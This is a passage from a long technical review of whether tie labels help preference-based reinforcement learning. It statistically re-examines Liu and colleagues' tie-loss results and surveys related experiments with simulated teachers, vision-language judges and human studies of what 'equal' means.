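| 7 | 499 | 652 | 153 | 82 | 953 |
| 8 | 596 | 653 | 56 | 93 | 248 |
| 9 | 510 | 596 | 86 | 99 | 936 |
| 10 | 915 | 943 | 28 | 21 | 969 |

Liu and colleagues summarise these results as an average gain of 27.34%. That figure leaves out tasks 1 and 3, where they report average gains of 40,490% and 3,188%.

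Percentage gains are misleading here because some baselines score close to zero. On Hopper_hop, PEBBLE rose from 0.17 to 20.33, a gain of 20 points or 11,860%, while SeqRank rose from 27.78 to 43.41, a gain of 16 points or 56%. Both agents still hop poorly compared with SAC, which earns 254 points on the true reward. Percentages also distort the results on the eight tasks behind the headline figure, though less. On task 5, a gain of 19 points, about 2% of SAC's score, counts as 30%, while a gain of 129 points on task 4 counts as 20%.

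The average gain over those eight tasks is 117 points. Adding the tie loss raised PEBBLE's average from 499 to 637. SeqRank, a newer algorithm, averaged 654 without the tie loss on the same label budgets, so the tie loss helped PEBBLE about as much as switching to SeqRank would have.

On task 8, every preference-based method scored at least twice as high as SAC trained on the true reward. An agent given the correct reward shouldn't do worse than agents that have to guess it, unless it has trouble finding the reward through exploration. SAC's scores on this task also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 248 and a standard deviation of 304. Luck in exploration probably decides many runs on this task, and perhaps on others too.

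### How much of this could be chance?

With five runs per condition, one lucky run can change an average a lot. The standard error estimates how much an average would typically change if someone repeated the experiment with new seeds. Liu and colleagues appear to have calculated their standard deviations by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five rather than four, so the standard error of each average is half its reported standard deviation.

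PEBBLE's gain on Point_mass_easy, from 1.25 to 677, is almost five standard errors, and MRN's is almost eight, so chance is a poor explanation for either. SeqRank's gain is 2.7 standard errors. RUNE's is only 1.1, because its average of 165 has a standard deviation of 289. That average and standard deviation are consistent with one run scoring about 740 and four scoring about 20.

The evidence is much weaker elsewhere. On task 9, PEBBLE gained 105 points with a standard error of about 180. Only seven of the 40 gains exceed two standard errors, and three of those are on Point_mass_easy.

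The standard deviations sometimes make it possible to work out how individual runs scored. On task 2, RUNE with the tie loss averaged 835.10 with a standard deviation of 329.80. If no run can score above 1,000, five runs can produce those figures only if four were perfect and one scored about 175. MRN's figures on the same task likewise imply four perfect runs and one of about 40. The average gain on this task therefore depends on how many runs succeeded, not on small improvements in every run.

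We can make a similar inference for Hopper_hop. When scores can't be negative, the standard deviation of five runs can be at most twice their average, and it reaches that limit only if four of the runs score zero. PEBBLE with the tie loss averaged 20.33 with a standard deviation of 40.46, almost exactly the limit, so one run must have scored about 100 and the other four almost nothing. RUNE and MRN show the same pattern, and SeqRank's numbers are consistent with two such runs. Across the four methods, that makes about five partial successes in 20 runs with the tie loss.

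The baselines had one partial success in 20, and it was better than any partial success the first three methods achieved with the tie loss. SeqRank's results without the tie loss are consistent with a single run scoring about 137. If the tie loss had no effect, a split at least as lopsided as five partial successes to one would occur about 18% of the time. Hopper_hop is therefore weak evidence of an effect, although it produced one of the paper's two most striking percentages.

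The results look stronger when pooled. Over the eight tasks in the headline figure, the average gain is 117 points, with a standard error of about 31 if the runs are independent. Also leaving out task 2 reduces the gain to 81 points, still more than two and a half standard errors. The method probably outperforms its baselines on average, even though few of the individual comparisons could show it.

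But the gains are also more uniform than the variation between runs would predict. Even if every true gain were as large as the one reported, about nine or ten of the 40 comparisons should have come out negative by chance, and none did. The probability of that is roughly one in 100,000. There may be an innocent explanation, such as each pair of runs sharing a seed. The two scores would then tend to rise and fall together, making the differences less noisy than the separate deviations suggest.

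The choice of tie weight is another possible reason. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 in all but six combinations and don't explain the exceptions, such as 0.01 for MRN on task 4. If they tried another weight wherever the first one fell short of the baseline, that would turn some losses into gains and inflate the average. With only six exceptions, this could explain some of the missing losses, but not the results on Point_mass_easy, where all four methods used 0.05.

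### Does the reward model get better?

Liu and colleagues also measured the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards, because a higher score doesn't prove that the reward model captures the teacher's preferences better. The tie loss lowered the average correlation in only seven of the 40 combinations. They interpreted this as a better understanding of human feedback, although no humans gave feedback in the study.

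This result supports their case more directly than the scores do, because it concerns the reward model itself. However, the two measures did not always improve together. The agent's scores rose in all 40 combinations, including seven in which the reward model matched the true reward less well.

In the other cases, the direction of cause between the correlation and the agent's success is uncertain. Liu and colleagues don't specify which states they used to compute the correlation. If they used the states that each agent visited, the true reward would have almost no variation for the learned reward to match when an agent never reached the goal, and much more when an agent reached it for any reason. The correlation could therefore rise because the agent succeeded. Scoring both reward models on the same set of clips, containing failures and successes, would remove this problem.

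### Gains rise with the share of ties

Liu and colleagues make two arguments that ties provide meaningful information for task completion. One is that the tie loss helps most where ties are most common. Across their results, they found a significant positive Spearman correlation between the percentage gain and the share of ties. This correlation uses only the rank of each result, so a gain of 50,000% counts the same as any other gain that ranked first.

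Using ranks doesn't remove the influence of the baseline, however. If an agent never reaches the goal, all its clips earn nothing and the teacher labels them equal. A failed baseline therefore creates ties, and it also makes the denominator of the percentage gain close to zero, so ties and percentage gains could be correlated even if the ties contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues measured the share of ties with PEBBLE and SeqRank, both of which failed completely on Point_mass_easy.

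At the other end of the ranking, only 4.65% of answers on task 10 were ties, and the baselines already averaged 915 points. SAC earned 969 on the true reward, so a method that matched it would have gained just 6%. Few ties and a small percentage gain occur together here because the task is nearly solved.

Measuring gains in points weakens the pattern. On Hopper_hop, at least 73% of the answers were ties and the average gain was 16 points, while on task 9, 11% were ties and the average gain was 86 points. Task 9 also gained more as a share of SAC's score, 9% compared with 6% on Hopper_hop. Point_mass_easy still has the largest gain and a very high share of ties, so the argument depends heavily on that task.

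On Task 10, only about 19 of the 400 labels (4.65%) were ties, yet all four methods improved. The gains, 19 to 37 points each, are small enough to be chance. If they are real, either so few ties are surprisingly informative or the tie loss does something besides passing on the teacher's judgement, such as keeping the predicted rewards from growing too far apart.

### Training on ties alone

Liu and colleagues' other argument comes from an experiment that varied the weights of the two losses. They used MRN on two tasks, Walker_walk and Pendulum_swingup, chosen so that one had many ties and the other few. Training on ties alone did worse than training on strict preferences alone, but they report that it "still positively contributes to performance improvements". They conclude that ties hold meaningful information about completing the task.

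That conclusion can't be right as it stands. Indifference labels alone fit a reward, its exact opposite and a constant reward equally well, so a reward model can't learn from them which behaviours succeed. These agents must have improved for some other reason.

The improvement could have other causes. The reward model starts with random weights, so its initial reward is arbitrary, and training on ties may flatten it only partly. In some runs, the reward that remains will happen to encourage movement, and Walker_walk gives partial credit just for an upright posture. If MRN kept PEBBLE's exploration phase, the agent had also practised a wide range of movements before it saw any labels. And if the ties did flatten the reward completely, SAC's bonus would keep the agent's actions varied, which might be enough to swing a pendulum up occasionally. The study did not include a comparison with an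 agent whose reward model received no labels.

In the same experiment, training on strict preferences and ties together did best, with only a slight decline when the two losses had equal weight. This would be expected if the two kinds of label are compatible, because a flexible network can then satisfy both and the exact weight matters little. But penalties that merely smooth the reward may also work over a range of weights, so the result doesn't show that ties helped by adding information. The slight decline also makes it harder to see why six combinations were given special weights, since there is little reason to tune a setting that hardly matters.

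Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the combined method may learn more slowly than either loss alone. They consider the final score more important than learning speed, because the teacher's labels are harder to get than simulated practice.

### What did the baselines do with the ties?

The baselines may have discarded their ties. If so, PEBBLE learned from fewer than 20 strict preferences on Point_mass_easy, while the new method learned from the same number plus at least 380 ties. The rise from 1.25 to 677 would then be good evidence that training on ties helps, whether through the information in them or through a side effect of the tie loss.

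If the baselines used soft labels, both methods trained on all 400 answers, and the experiment compared two formulas for the same data. The largest difference may be the weight of the *strict* preferences. When 95% of the answers are ties, the new method raises that weight relative to the ties by a factor of about 380, though this is only a rough guide because the two losses have different shapes. Discarding the ties would also stop them from outweighing the strict preferences, and might have achieved the same gain.

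Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether their four baselines discarded ties. They write that earlier methods "largely ignored equal preference information", and that all four baselines learn with the cross-entropy loss, which they define only over a data set of strict preferences. Both statements suggest that the baselines discarded ties. But they code a tie as 0.5 when they describe the teacher's answers, and they mention no step that removes ties from the baselines' data.

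Their choice of teacher also suggests that they used soft labels. Lee and colleagues programmed this teacher to answer a tie with a soft label in their 2021 benchmark, and they tested PEBBLE with it. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from preferences that contain errors, uses the same threshold rule and the same label. Someone who used this teacher without changing the baseline would probably get soft labels, because discarding the ties would take an extra step.

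Soft labels are perhaps the more likely reading, but the published description isn't clear enough to confirm it. The claim that earlier methods ignored ties may mean only that they had no separate loss for ties. The loss over strict preferences appears as one part of the new method, which has to separate strict preferences from ties.

This uncertainty also makes a test of the tie threshold harder to interpret. On Pendulum_swingup, Liu and colleagues raised the threshold so that the teacher labeled more pairs equal, and the advantage over the baseline grew. If the baseline discarded ties, both methods had the same number of strict preferences at each threshold, so the growing advantage must have come from training on the ties. If the baseline used soft labels, the advantage may have grown because ties displaced strict preferences in its training data. In either case, the test shows that the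 advantage isn't limited to a threshold of 0.1.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The most similar later test is by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who compared discarding ties with using soft labels when training a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next in an environment. Their simulated teacher prefers whichever of two predicted sequences is closer to what really happened, and labels the pair a tie when the errors are identical. They tested both treatments with two training methods on a maze, a sliding puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban, using 10,000 labels and five seeds.

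The study found no consistent difference between discarding ties and using soft labels. The largest difference was on Sokoban, where soft labels cut the simpler method's prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. With the study's own method on the same game, soft labels did slightly worse, at 0.085 against 0.078. If the two options were equally interchangeable in Liu and colleagues' experiment, it would hardly matter which one the baselines used. But the study is weak evidence for that, because it measured prediction error and not success. The choice would be most likely to matter on Point_mass_easy, where more than 95% of the answers were ties.

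## Do other experiments in robotics and control agree?

Other experiments agree in part. Simulated robots learned a person's reward faster when they used ties than when they ignored them, and a simulated four-legged robot did better with a teacher who could call ties than with one who always picked a winner. A test on learned world models found no consistent effect. None of these experiments both compared keeping ties with discarding them and measured success at a task, so they don't settle the question Liu and colleagues left open.

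### Keeping the button but ignoring the answer

An "About Equal" button can help a robot learn by adding a new kind of answer and by sparing the person from guessing. Because there is less guessing, the robot could learn faster even if it discarded every tie. Suppose the true gap between two trajectories is 1. Under the choice model of Bıyık and colleagues, a person who has to pick a side picks the worse trajectory 27% of the time. With the button, and a minimum perceivable difference of 1, the same person picks the better trajectory 50% of the time, calls a tie 38% of the time and picks the worse one 12% of the time.

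To separate the two effects, Bıyık and colleagues gave their simulated people the button in both conditions. In one condition the robot updated its estimate of the reward weights after a tie. In the other it ignored the tie and crossed the question off its list so that it would not ask it again. They ran both conditions with 100 randomly drawn reward functions on four tasks:

- Driver, a simulated car that shares the road with another vehicle
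- Tosser, a robot that throws a small object towards baskets
- Fetch, a robot arm that reaches for an object among obstacles
- LDS, an abstract linear system with six state variables and three controls

Using the ties improved the learned weights on Driver, Tosser and Fetch, and made very little difference on LDS. This held whether the robot chose questions by information gain or by the older volume-removal rule. This comparison is the most direct evidence that correct ties carry information about the reward, because people had the same button in both conditions and only the robot's use of their ties differed.

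The set-up favoured ties, though. The simulated people answered according to the same choice model that the robot used to interpret them, with the same minimum perceivable difference. The robot also chose its questions from a pool of 500,000. If it ignores a tie, its beliefs stay the same, so its next question may be almost the same as the last one and may well end in another tie. A robot that asked about random pairs would not get stuck like this, and it might lose less by ignoring ties.

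In a further experiment, Bıyık and colleagues gave each simulated person a different minimum perceivable difference, drawn between 0 and 2. People at 0 never call a tie, and people at 2 call one 76% of the time when two trajectories are equal. Robots that had to estimate this difference learned more slowly than robots that were given it, but faster than robots whose users had no button for ties. Part of the advantage over having no button comes from users giving fewer wrong answers, so it can't be credited to the ties alone.

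These tests all measured learning by how closely the learned weights agreed with the true ones, not by task completion. Bıyık and colleagues drew the true weights from all directions with equal probability, and one of Tosser's four features is how close the object lands to a basket. About half of the simulated people therefore disliked having the object land near a basket, and a robot that learned such a person's preferences perfectly might deliberately miss the basket. The experiment shows that ties help a robot learn what its teacher wants, whether or not the teacher wants the task completed. It doesn't show how real people use the button, because everyone who filled the 27 places in the user studies had to choose a side.

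### A teacher who calls ties and a teacher who skips

Lee and colleagues did measure how well the agent performed. They trained agents with several simulated teachers and ran each combination ten times. In one task, Quadruped, a four-legged robot learns to walk. The "Equal" teacher, which calls ties, was more useful on this task than the "Oracle", which always prefers the segment with the higher return. But the "Skip" teacher, which never calls a tie and doesn't judge poor segments, was also more useful than the Oracle.

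The table shows how the three teachers would answer in the earlier example where the tie threshold is 2.5 points. The skip threshold is then 2.5 points too.

| True returns of the two segments | Oracle | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | prefers the second | tie | no label |
| 20 and 21 | prefers the second | tie | prefers the second |
| 1 and 20 | prefers the second | prefers the second | prefers the second |

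If returns are never negative, two segments that both earn less than 2.5 points must be within 2.5 points of each other. The Equal teacher would therefore label as a tie every pair that the Skip teacher skips. Neither teacher gives a strict preference between two very poor segments.

Strict preferences between clips with similar returns may do harm even when they are correct. The Oracle gives the same label to returns of 1 and 2 as to returns of 1 and 20, and training with cross-entropy loss pushes the predicted gap wider without limit in both cases. If two clips show a robot lying on the ground, and one earns slightly more because a leg twitched, the reward model has to separate them somehow and may learn to reward twitching. Removing the label or replacing it with a tie prevents this. The benefit on Quadruped may therefore come from removing strict preferences rather than from the ties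 that replaced them.

The Skip result supports this explanation more strongly if skipped questions counted toward the question budget. In the published pseudocode, each feedback session draws a fixed number of pairs and asks the teacher about each one, with no step to replace a skipped pair. Skipped questions therefore seem to count, although Lee and colleagues don't say so in their text. If the teacher skipped a quarter of 2,000 questions, the reward model would learn from 1,500 labels and the Oracle's model from 2,000. An agent that does better with fewer labels is good evidence that the missing ones were harmful. If the software did replace skipped pairs, the Skip teacher's agent would have had just as many labels as the Oracle's, but on better segments, and could have done better for that reason instead.

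Lee and colleagues also describe the Skip teacher inconsistently. When they discuss the results, they write that it skips pairs with similar behaviours. Under their published rule, it skips only pairs with poor behaviours, so it would still judge a pair with returns of 20 and 21, and no teacher in the experiment discards all ties. If the software followed the description instead, skipping would be close to discarding ties, and the Quadruped result would suggest that discarding them is also better than forcing a choice.

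The benefit may also be limited to certain tasks. Lee and colleagues mention it for hard tasks such as Quadruped, where they measured true return, but not for Button Press and Sweep Into, the two robot-arm tasks where they measured success rates. They also chose tasks with dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, because sparse rewards would have added the problem of exploration. Their experiment therefore has few of the exact ties between complete failures that dominated Liu and colleagues' most successful task.

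Ties may also help on Quadruped simply by making labels less extreme, but one experiment gives weak evidence against this. Lee and colleagues softened every label, so that the training targets were 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%, and found only marginal gains. The evidence is weak because they used a different walking task and a teacher who made mistakes.

### More ties and higher returns

Lee and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing which pairs to show the Equal teacher, again on Quadruped and with 2,000 questions. The methods that chose pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced more ties than the others, and their agents earned higher returns. A large share of ties therefore doesn't mean that the questions were wasted.

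The ties may not have caused the higher returns, because the methods also differed in which strict preferences they collected. One method picks pairs it considers uncertain, meaning that the model's predicted preference is close to 50%. Labeling such a pair a tie has almost no immediate effect, because the soft label is close to what the model already predicts. It can only keep the prediction from drifting later, when other labels change the network.

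Another method trains three networks and picks pairs on which they disagree. One network may give the first segment a 90% chance of being preferred and another only 10%. A tie then pulls both toward 50%, with a strength of 0.4 in opposite directions. Ties should therefore be more useful when pairs are chosen by disagreement than when they are chosen because the model already rates them as close. The published comparison can't confirm this, because it counts the ties but does not remove them from training.

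### Ties between predictions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues removed ties from training in the world-model experiment described earlier. In their basic method, the questions are about randomly chosen transitions, while their own method, RENEW, concentrates the questions on situations where three networks disagree. The table gives the error in predicting what happens next in three environments, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

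| Environment | Method | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Basic | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding puzzle | Basic | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding puzzle | RENEW | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban | Basic | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Sokoban | RENEW | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

Including ties lowered the average error in three of the six comparisons, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues kept excluding ties by default, and concluded that their method is not sensitive to whether ties are included.

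How the pairs were built may explain why ties mattered so little. Both guesses in a pair come from the model itself, and if they are identical, the teacher must call a tie. The model assigns identical guesses the same likelihood whatever its parameters are, so the gap between their likelihoods is already zero and the label changes nothing. As the model improves, its guesses coincide more often, so more of the ties become useless.

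Even a tie between two different guesses may not improve the model much. If each guess puts one tile in the wrong place, a soft label makes the two mistakes equally likely without making the correct state any likelier. Similarly, a tie between two failed attempts at a task doesn't make a successful attempt any likelier. The experiment did not measure task success, because no agent used these models to attempt a task.

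### Vision-language models as teachers

Some researchers now replace the human teacher with a *vision-language model*, which can answer questions about images. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to judge pictures of a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. They compared several methods, with five seeds per method, and measured each agent's success rate over 20 attempts at the end of training.

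One of these was RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that queries a model twice about each pair of pictures. The model first describes the two pictures, then chooses between them or answers −1 if it is "unsure or there is no meaningful difference". The software drops every −1. Because that label covers both ties and uncertainty, a developer who wanted to train on the ties could not separate them from the unsure answers.

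The same study included a simpler method, in which each pair was judged once, with an instruction to give a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle. Comparing the two methods is a rough test of whether dropping ties works better than forcing a choice. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

| Task | Forced choice | Ties dropped (RL-VLM-F) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
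| Open a drawer | 89 ± 5 | 92 ± 5 | 86 ± 10 |
| Close a door | 39 ± 21 | 39 ± 16 | 100 ± 0 |
| Press a button | 38 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 | 88 ± 8 |

Neither method has a clear advantage, but the standard errors are so large that the experiment could easily miss a difference of 20 points on the last two tasks. RL-VLM-F also had the benefit of describing the pictures before answering, so the methods differ in more than their treatment of ties. Katkuri and colleagues do not report how often the model answered −1, and none of their methods trained on ties.

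### Ranked lists and tied groups

Katkuri and colleagues mainly propose having the model rank three, four or five pictures at once. Forbidding ties does more harm in such a ranking than in a comparison of two pictures. Suppose five pictures show one open drawer and four closed ones. A complete ranking implies ten pairwise preferences, of which four correctly put the open drawer first and six put the closed drawers in an arbitrary order. A ranking that allowed tied groups would keep the four correct preferences and record the other six pairs as ties.

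Arbitrary preferences do limited damage if they are random, because they cancel out on average. They can do more harm if the labeller breaks ties consistently, for instance by preferring pictures with the gripper on the left, because the reward model can learn to reward the gripper's position.

In one result that fits this concern, Katkuri and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and trained on all of them, and the success rate for pressing the button fell from 45% with four pictures per ranking to 7% with five. But the success rate for opening the drawer rose slightly, from 84% to 89%. Arbitrary preferences are therefore only one possible explanation for the drop, and a condition that allowed tied groups would have tested it.

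For the button task, Katkuri and colleagues instead told the model how to break ties. It had to compare how far the button was pressed and, only if that looked the same, prefer the picture with the fingertips closer to the button. A teacher who cares only about success would label two pictures of an unpressed button a tie. This rule turns that tie into a strict preference for progress, which may be more useful to an agent that hasn't yet succeeded.

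Tied groups can also reduce the number of questions a teacher must answer when software builds a long ranked list over time. Suppose the software keeps 70 clips in seven ranked groups of ten, and places each new clip by comparing it with one from the middle group. If the teacher judges the two clips equal, the new clip joins that group, and the software can infer 60 strict preferences from the one answer, because the clip must be better than the 30 below and worse than the 30 above. If the software discarded the tie, it could not yet place the clip.

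These implied preferences are only as reliable as the groups. A teacher with a threshold may put one clip near the top of a group and another near the bottom of the group above, even if their returns are almost equal or in the wrong order. The list then turns a chain of small differences into confident labels. SeqRank also relies on transitivity, but Liu and colleagues' gain with it does not show whether tied groups would help, because the tie loss compares only the two segments in a pair.

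### Known failures as an anchor

A tie does not show whether two clips are both good or both bad. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, supply that information by assuming that random behaviour is bad. They let an agent act at random for 50,000 steps, label every step with the lowest reward the task can give, and train the reward model to predict that reward. They also add the same data to the agent's memory and let it practise briefly, so that the first questions put to the teacher are about behaviour that differs from the random data. Ordinary preference learning then begins.

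Muslimani and Taylor added this procedure to four preference-based methods on nine simulated tasks, with five seeds each. It significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. With two measures and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce fewer than four significant results on average. For five of the nine tasks, which used robot arms, they measured success rates, so this evidence bears more directly on task completion than most of the evidence on ties.

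The procedure has an effect on the reward model similar to that of tie labels, although it did not test them. If every random step earns the same reward, any two random clips of equal length have the same return. The 50,000 steps make 1,000 separate clips of 50 steps, or about 500,000 pairs, and the procedure effectively treats all of these pairs as ties without querying the teacher. Its success supports the idea that removing false differences between failures helps an agent, although the practice phase may also have contributed.

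The same result suggests that a teacher's ties between random failures are less valuable. If an engineer can get half a million of them for free, there is little reason to pay a person for a few hundred more. A teacher's ties would be more useful for failures that random behaviour doesn't produce, such as a robot grasping the drawer handle and pushing instead of pulling.

A constant reward fits the low labels as well as it fits ties, so the reward model still needs strict preferences. But the low labels could make ties informative. If the teacher rates a new clip equal to a known failure, the new clip is probably a failure too. A tie with a known success would likewise identify another success. Combining ties with clips whose outcome is known would be a simple extension of both methods, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

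### When are ties likely to help?

Taken together, these results suggest four conditions that favour ties, though the experiments tested only some of them, and only indirectly.

The role of *sparse success* is an inference. Ties should help most when nearly every attempt fails and the reward model has learned spurious differences between the failures. Liu and colleagues' largest gain came from a task like this, but no experiment has compared sparse and dense rewards on the same task to see where ties help more. The Quadruped result suggests that sparse success isn't necessary, since a teacher who called ties helped there even with a dense reward.

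*Varied tied pairs* should teach the reward model more, because a tie between nearly identical clips rules out very little. When Katkuri and colleagues had the model rank pictures from different stages of opening the drawer, the success rate over three seeds was 93%, compared with 27% for pictures chosen at random. Those three seeds were unusually poor for the random condition, which averaged 49% over five, but the difference is still large. The rankings contained no ties, so it is still an inference that variety also makes ties more useful.

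Mathematically, a reward model needs some strict preferences if it has no other information about which behaviour is better. How many it needs is an open question. An experiment could hold the ties fixed and vary the number of strict preferences, but in all of these studies the ties and strict preferences changed together.

*A suitable threshold* has some experimental support. Bıyık and colleagues found that the button remained useful across a range of thresholds, and Liu and colleagues found that their method's advantage on one task grew when they raised the threshold. But neither group looked for the point at which ties begin to hide successes. Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it spends at the goal, and the teacher calls a tie whenever two returns differ by less than 2.5. A clip in which the robot spends two steps at the goal then ties with a clip in which it never arrives.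 The simulated teachers mostly avoid this problem because their threshold is close to zero while the agent is still failing. A person with a fixed threshold would make this mistake from the start, when the reward model has the fewest successes to learn from.

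## What do people mean when they call two behaviours equal?

A simulated teacher labels two behaviours equal when their true returns are close, so its ties always mean the same thing. But a person may answer "equal" for at least six reasons. The usual losses pull the two predicted rewards together whatever the reason, although this is right for only some of them.

| What the person means | Example | Effect of pulling the rewards together |
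|---|---|---|
| The two are equally good | Two routes of the same length | Correct |
| The difference is too small to see | Speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second | Nearly correct, unless success depends on the small difference |
| Both failed | One robot falls forwards, the other backwards | Correct for success, but may erase credit for progress |
| Both succeeded | One robot opens a drawer smoothly, the other jerkily | Correct for success, but may erase differences in quality |
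| The two are hard to compare | One robot is quick but spills, the other is slow but tidy | Sets an exchange rate that the person never gave |
| The person didn't look carefully | One robot succeeds, the other fails | May give success and failure similar rewards |

### Progress and end state

People may prefer one clip to another even when both have the same return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a simulated delivery van on a grid. A move on an ordinary road scores −1, reaching the destination scores +50 and hitting a sheep scores −50. Participants learned the rules by driving the van, then compared clips of three moves and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers and analysed 1,812 others from 50 people.

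Suppose the van is six moves from its destination. In one clip it drives two moves closer, and in another it drives two moves further away. Both clips have a return of −2, so a simulated teacher calls a tie, but most people would probably prefer the van that gets closer. Knox and colleagues explain this with *regret*, which measures how much a clip gives up compared with the best possible driving:

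$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(R + V(\text{end})\big).$$

Here $R$ is the clip's return and $V$ is the highest return still available from a position. The van can earn at most 45 points from six moves away, 47 from four and 43 from eight. The clip that approaches the destination therefore has a regret of 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0, and the clip that moves away has a regret of 4.

Regret predicted the participants' answers better than return did. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for a coin toss. A model that could weight each part of regret freely had a loss of 0.55. It gave the value of the end position almost as much weight as the return (0.32 against 0.34), and the value of the start position about half as much (−0.18). With those weights, a participant would prefer the approaching van 78% of the time. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) builds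 a training method on a similar assumption, that an evaluator prefers an agent moving towards its goal to one moving away, even when their average distance from the goal is the same.

Two vans that have delivered nothing can have equal returns, but a person may still prefer the one that has made more progress. When people who judge by progress call two failures equal, the two probably made similar progress. Such a tie is less likely to erase a useful progress signal than a tie from a simulated teacher that rewards only success.

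However, regret can rate a success and an unfinished attempt as equal. Suppose one clip shows the last three moves of a delivery, for a return of 48, and another shows the first three moves of a ten-move trip, for a return of −3. If both vans take the best route, both clips have zero regret, and a teacher who judges only the driving would label them equal. Training on summed rewards would then lower the reward for arriving towards the reward for being on the way. Real people would probably rate the clips equal less often than someone who judged strictly by regret. With the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted, participants would prefer the arriving van 88% of the time.

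*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what a model learns when teachers judge by regret but training assumes they judge by summed reward. The model learns a score for each action, called the *optimal advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The tie between the two vans is correct on this scale, because neither made a bad move. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score behaves optimally. The tie should therefore do most harm when teachers judge the driving in some answers and the outcome in others.

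Developers have some influence over what people mean by "equal". Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained participants to judge either by return or by regret, and their answers then closely followed the rule they had been taught. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules and settings. A developer who wants to train on ties could therefore teach people when to call two behaviours equal, although in a follow-up experiment the training did not always carry over to a new task.

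### Differences people cannot see

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of simulated-robot clips whose returns differed by 500, 100 or 10 points. The smaller the difference, the less often people chose the clip with the higher return.

Software often selects these pairs. Many methods choose pairs on which several reward networks disagree, and Mu and colleagues argue mathematically that this rule favours pairs with similar returns. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) gave people a "skip" button because such pairs often looked identical to them. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use ties, because the networks learn most from ties on pairs where they disagree.

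When a person can't see a difference between two behaviours, it is usually small, so giving both the same reward is usually a small mistake. But a gripper that stops a millimetre short of a drawer handle looks much like one that touches it, and only the one that touches it can open the drawer. Labelling those two clips as equal would hide the difference that matters most for the task.

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people are unable to choose. Five people watched the same 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, each pair alongside a reference video. They said which robot was closer to the reference in body height and tilt, or answered "can't decide". On the closest pairs, about 60% of the answers were "can't decide", while on pairs more than 0.4 apart on the study's scale, everyone could choose.

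When people chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the closest pairs. If everyone who couldn't decide had tossed a coin, the answers on those pairs would still have been right at least 62% of the time.

The robots in a close pair can look clearly different. On the study's scale, a level robot that stands 8 centimetres too tall is as far from the target as a robot of the right height that leans by 4 degrees. It is hard to say which of these is closer to the target, especially as participants could weigh height and tilt however they liked. Some of the "can't decide" answers may therefore mean that participants found the two errors hard to compare.

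Kadokawa and colleagues use the same label, 0.5, for pairs that are equally good and pairs that are hard to rank. They leave these pairs out of the reward model's training and use them to train a second network, which predicts whether people can judge a pair. The robot earns extra reward for behaviour that people can easily judge against its earlier attempts. In simulation, when the teacher found small differences hardest to judge, this method reached the target with the fewest questions. A simplified version needed more than three times as many, and a standard method that compared clips from a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 questions. Ties can thus help even if the reward model never trains on them, but here they are used to choose better questions rather than to identify successful behaviours.

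### Asking which pair is easier

Another kind of question can provide some of the same information as a tie. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *distinguishability query*, in which a person looks at two pairs of clips, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and gives a preference only for that pair.

Suppose pair A shows a success and a failure, and pair B shows a fast failure and a slow one. If the person finds pair A easier and prefers the success, the differences in return satisfy

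$$|d_B| < d_A.$$

The two failures may differ in value, but they must differ by less than success and failure do. The reward model therefore learns that speed matters less than success in this case, even if the person's tie threshold is unknown. The preference on pair A also shows which direction is better, which ties alone can't show.

Feng and colleagues report that their method has the potential to learn faster and from less data, particularly on classical control tasks. This depends on how people interpret "easier to tell apart". Two clips may be easy to tell apart because the robots take different routes, even if the person values both routes equally.

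### Why ties need not chain

Suppose three robots walk at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per second. A viewer prefers faster walking but notices only differences greater than 0.15. The viewer calls the first and second robots equal, and the second and third equal, but prefers the third to the first.

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce named this pattern a *semiorder*. A person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if

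$$u(x) > u(y) + \delta,$$

where $u$ is the value of an option and $\delta$ is the tie threshold. Strict preferences chain under this rule, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Ties do not.

If both of the viewer's ties meant exact equality, the first and third robots would also be equal, which contradicts the strict preference. A reward model trained on soft labels has the lowest total loss on the three answers when neighbouring robots are 0.76 apart in predicted return and the slowest and fastest are 1.51 apart. The model therefore ranks all three robots correctly, even though the viewer never stated a preference involving the middle one.

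Software that merges tied clips into groups has more trouble with a semiorder. If it puts every tied pair in the same group, all three robots end up together, and it cannot represent the strict preference between two of them.

### Equal or impossible to compare?

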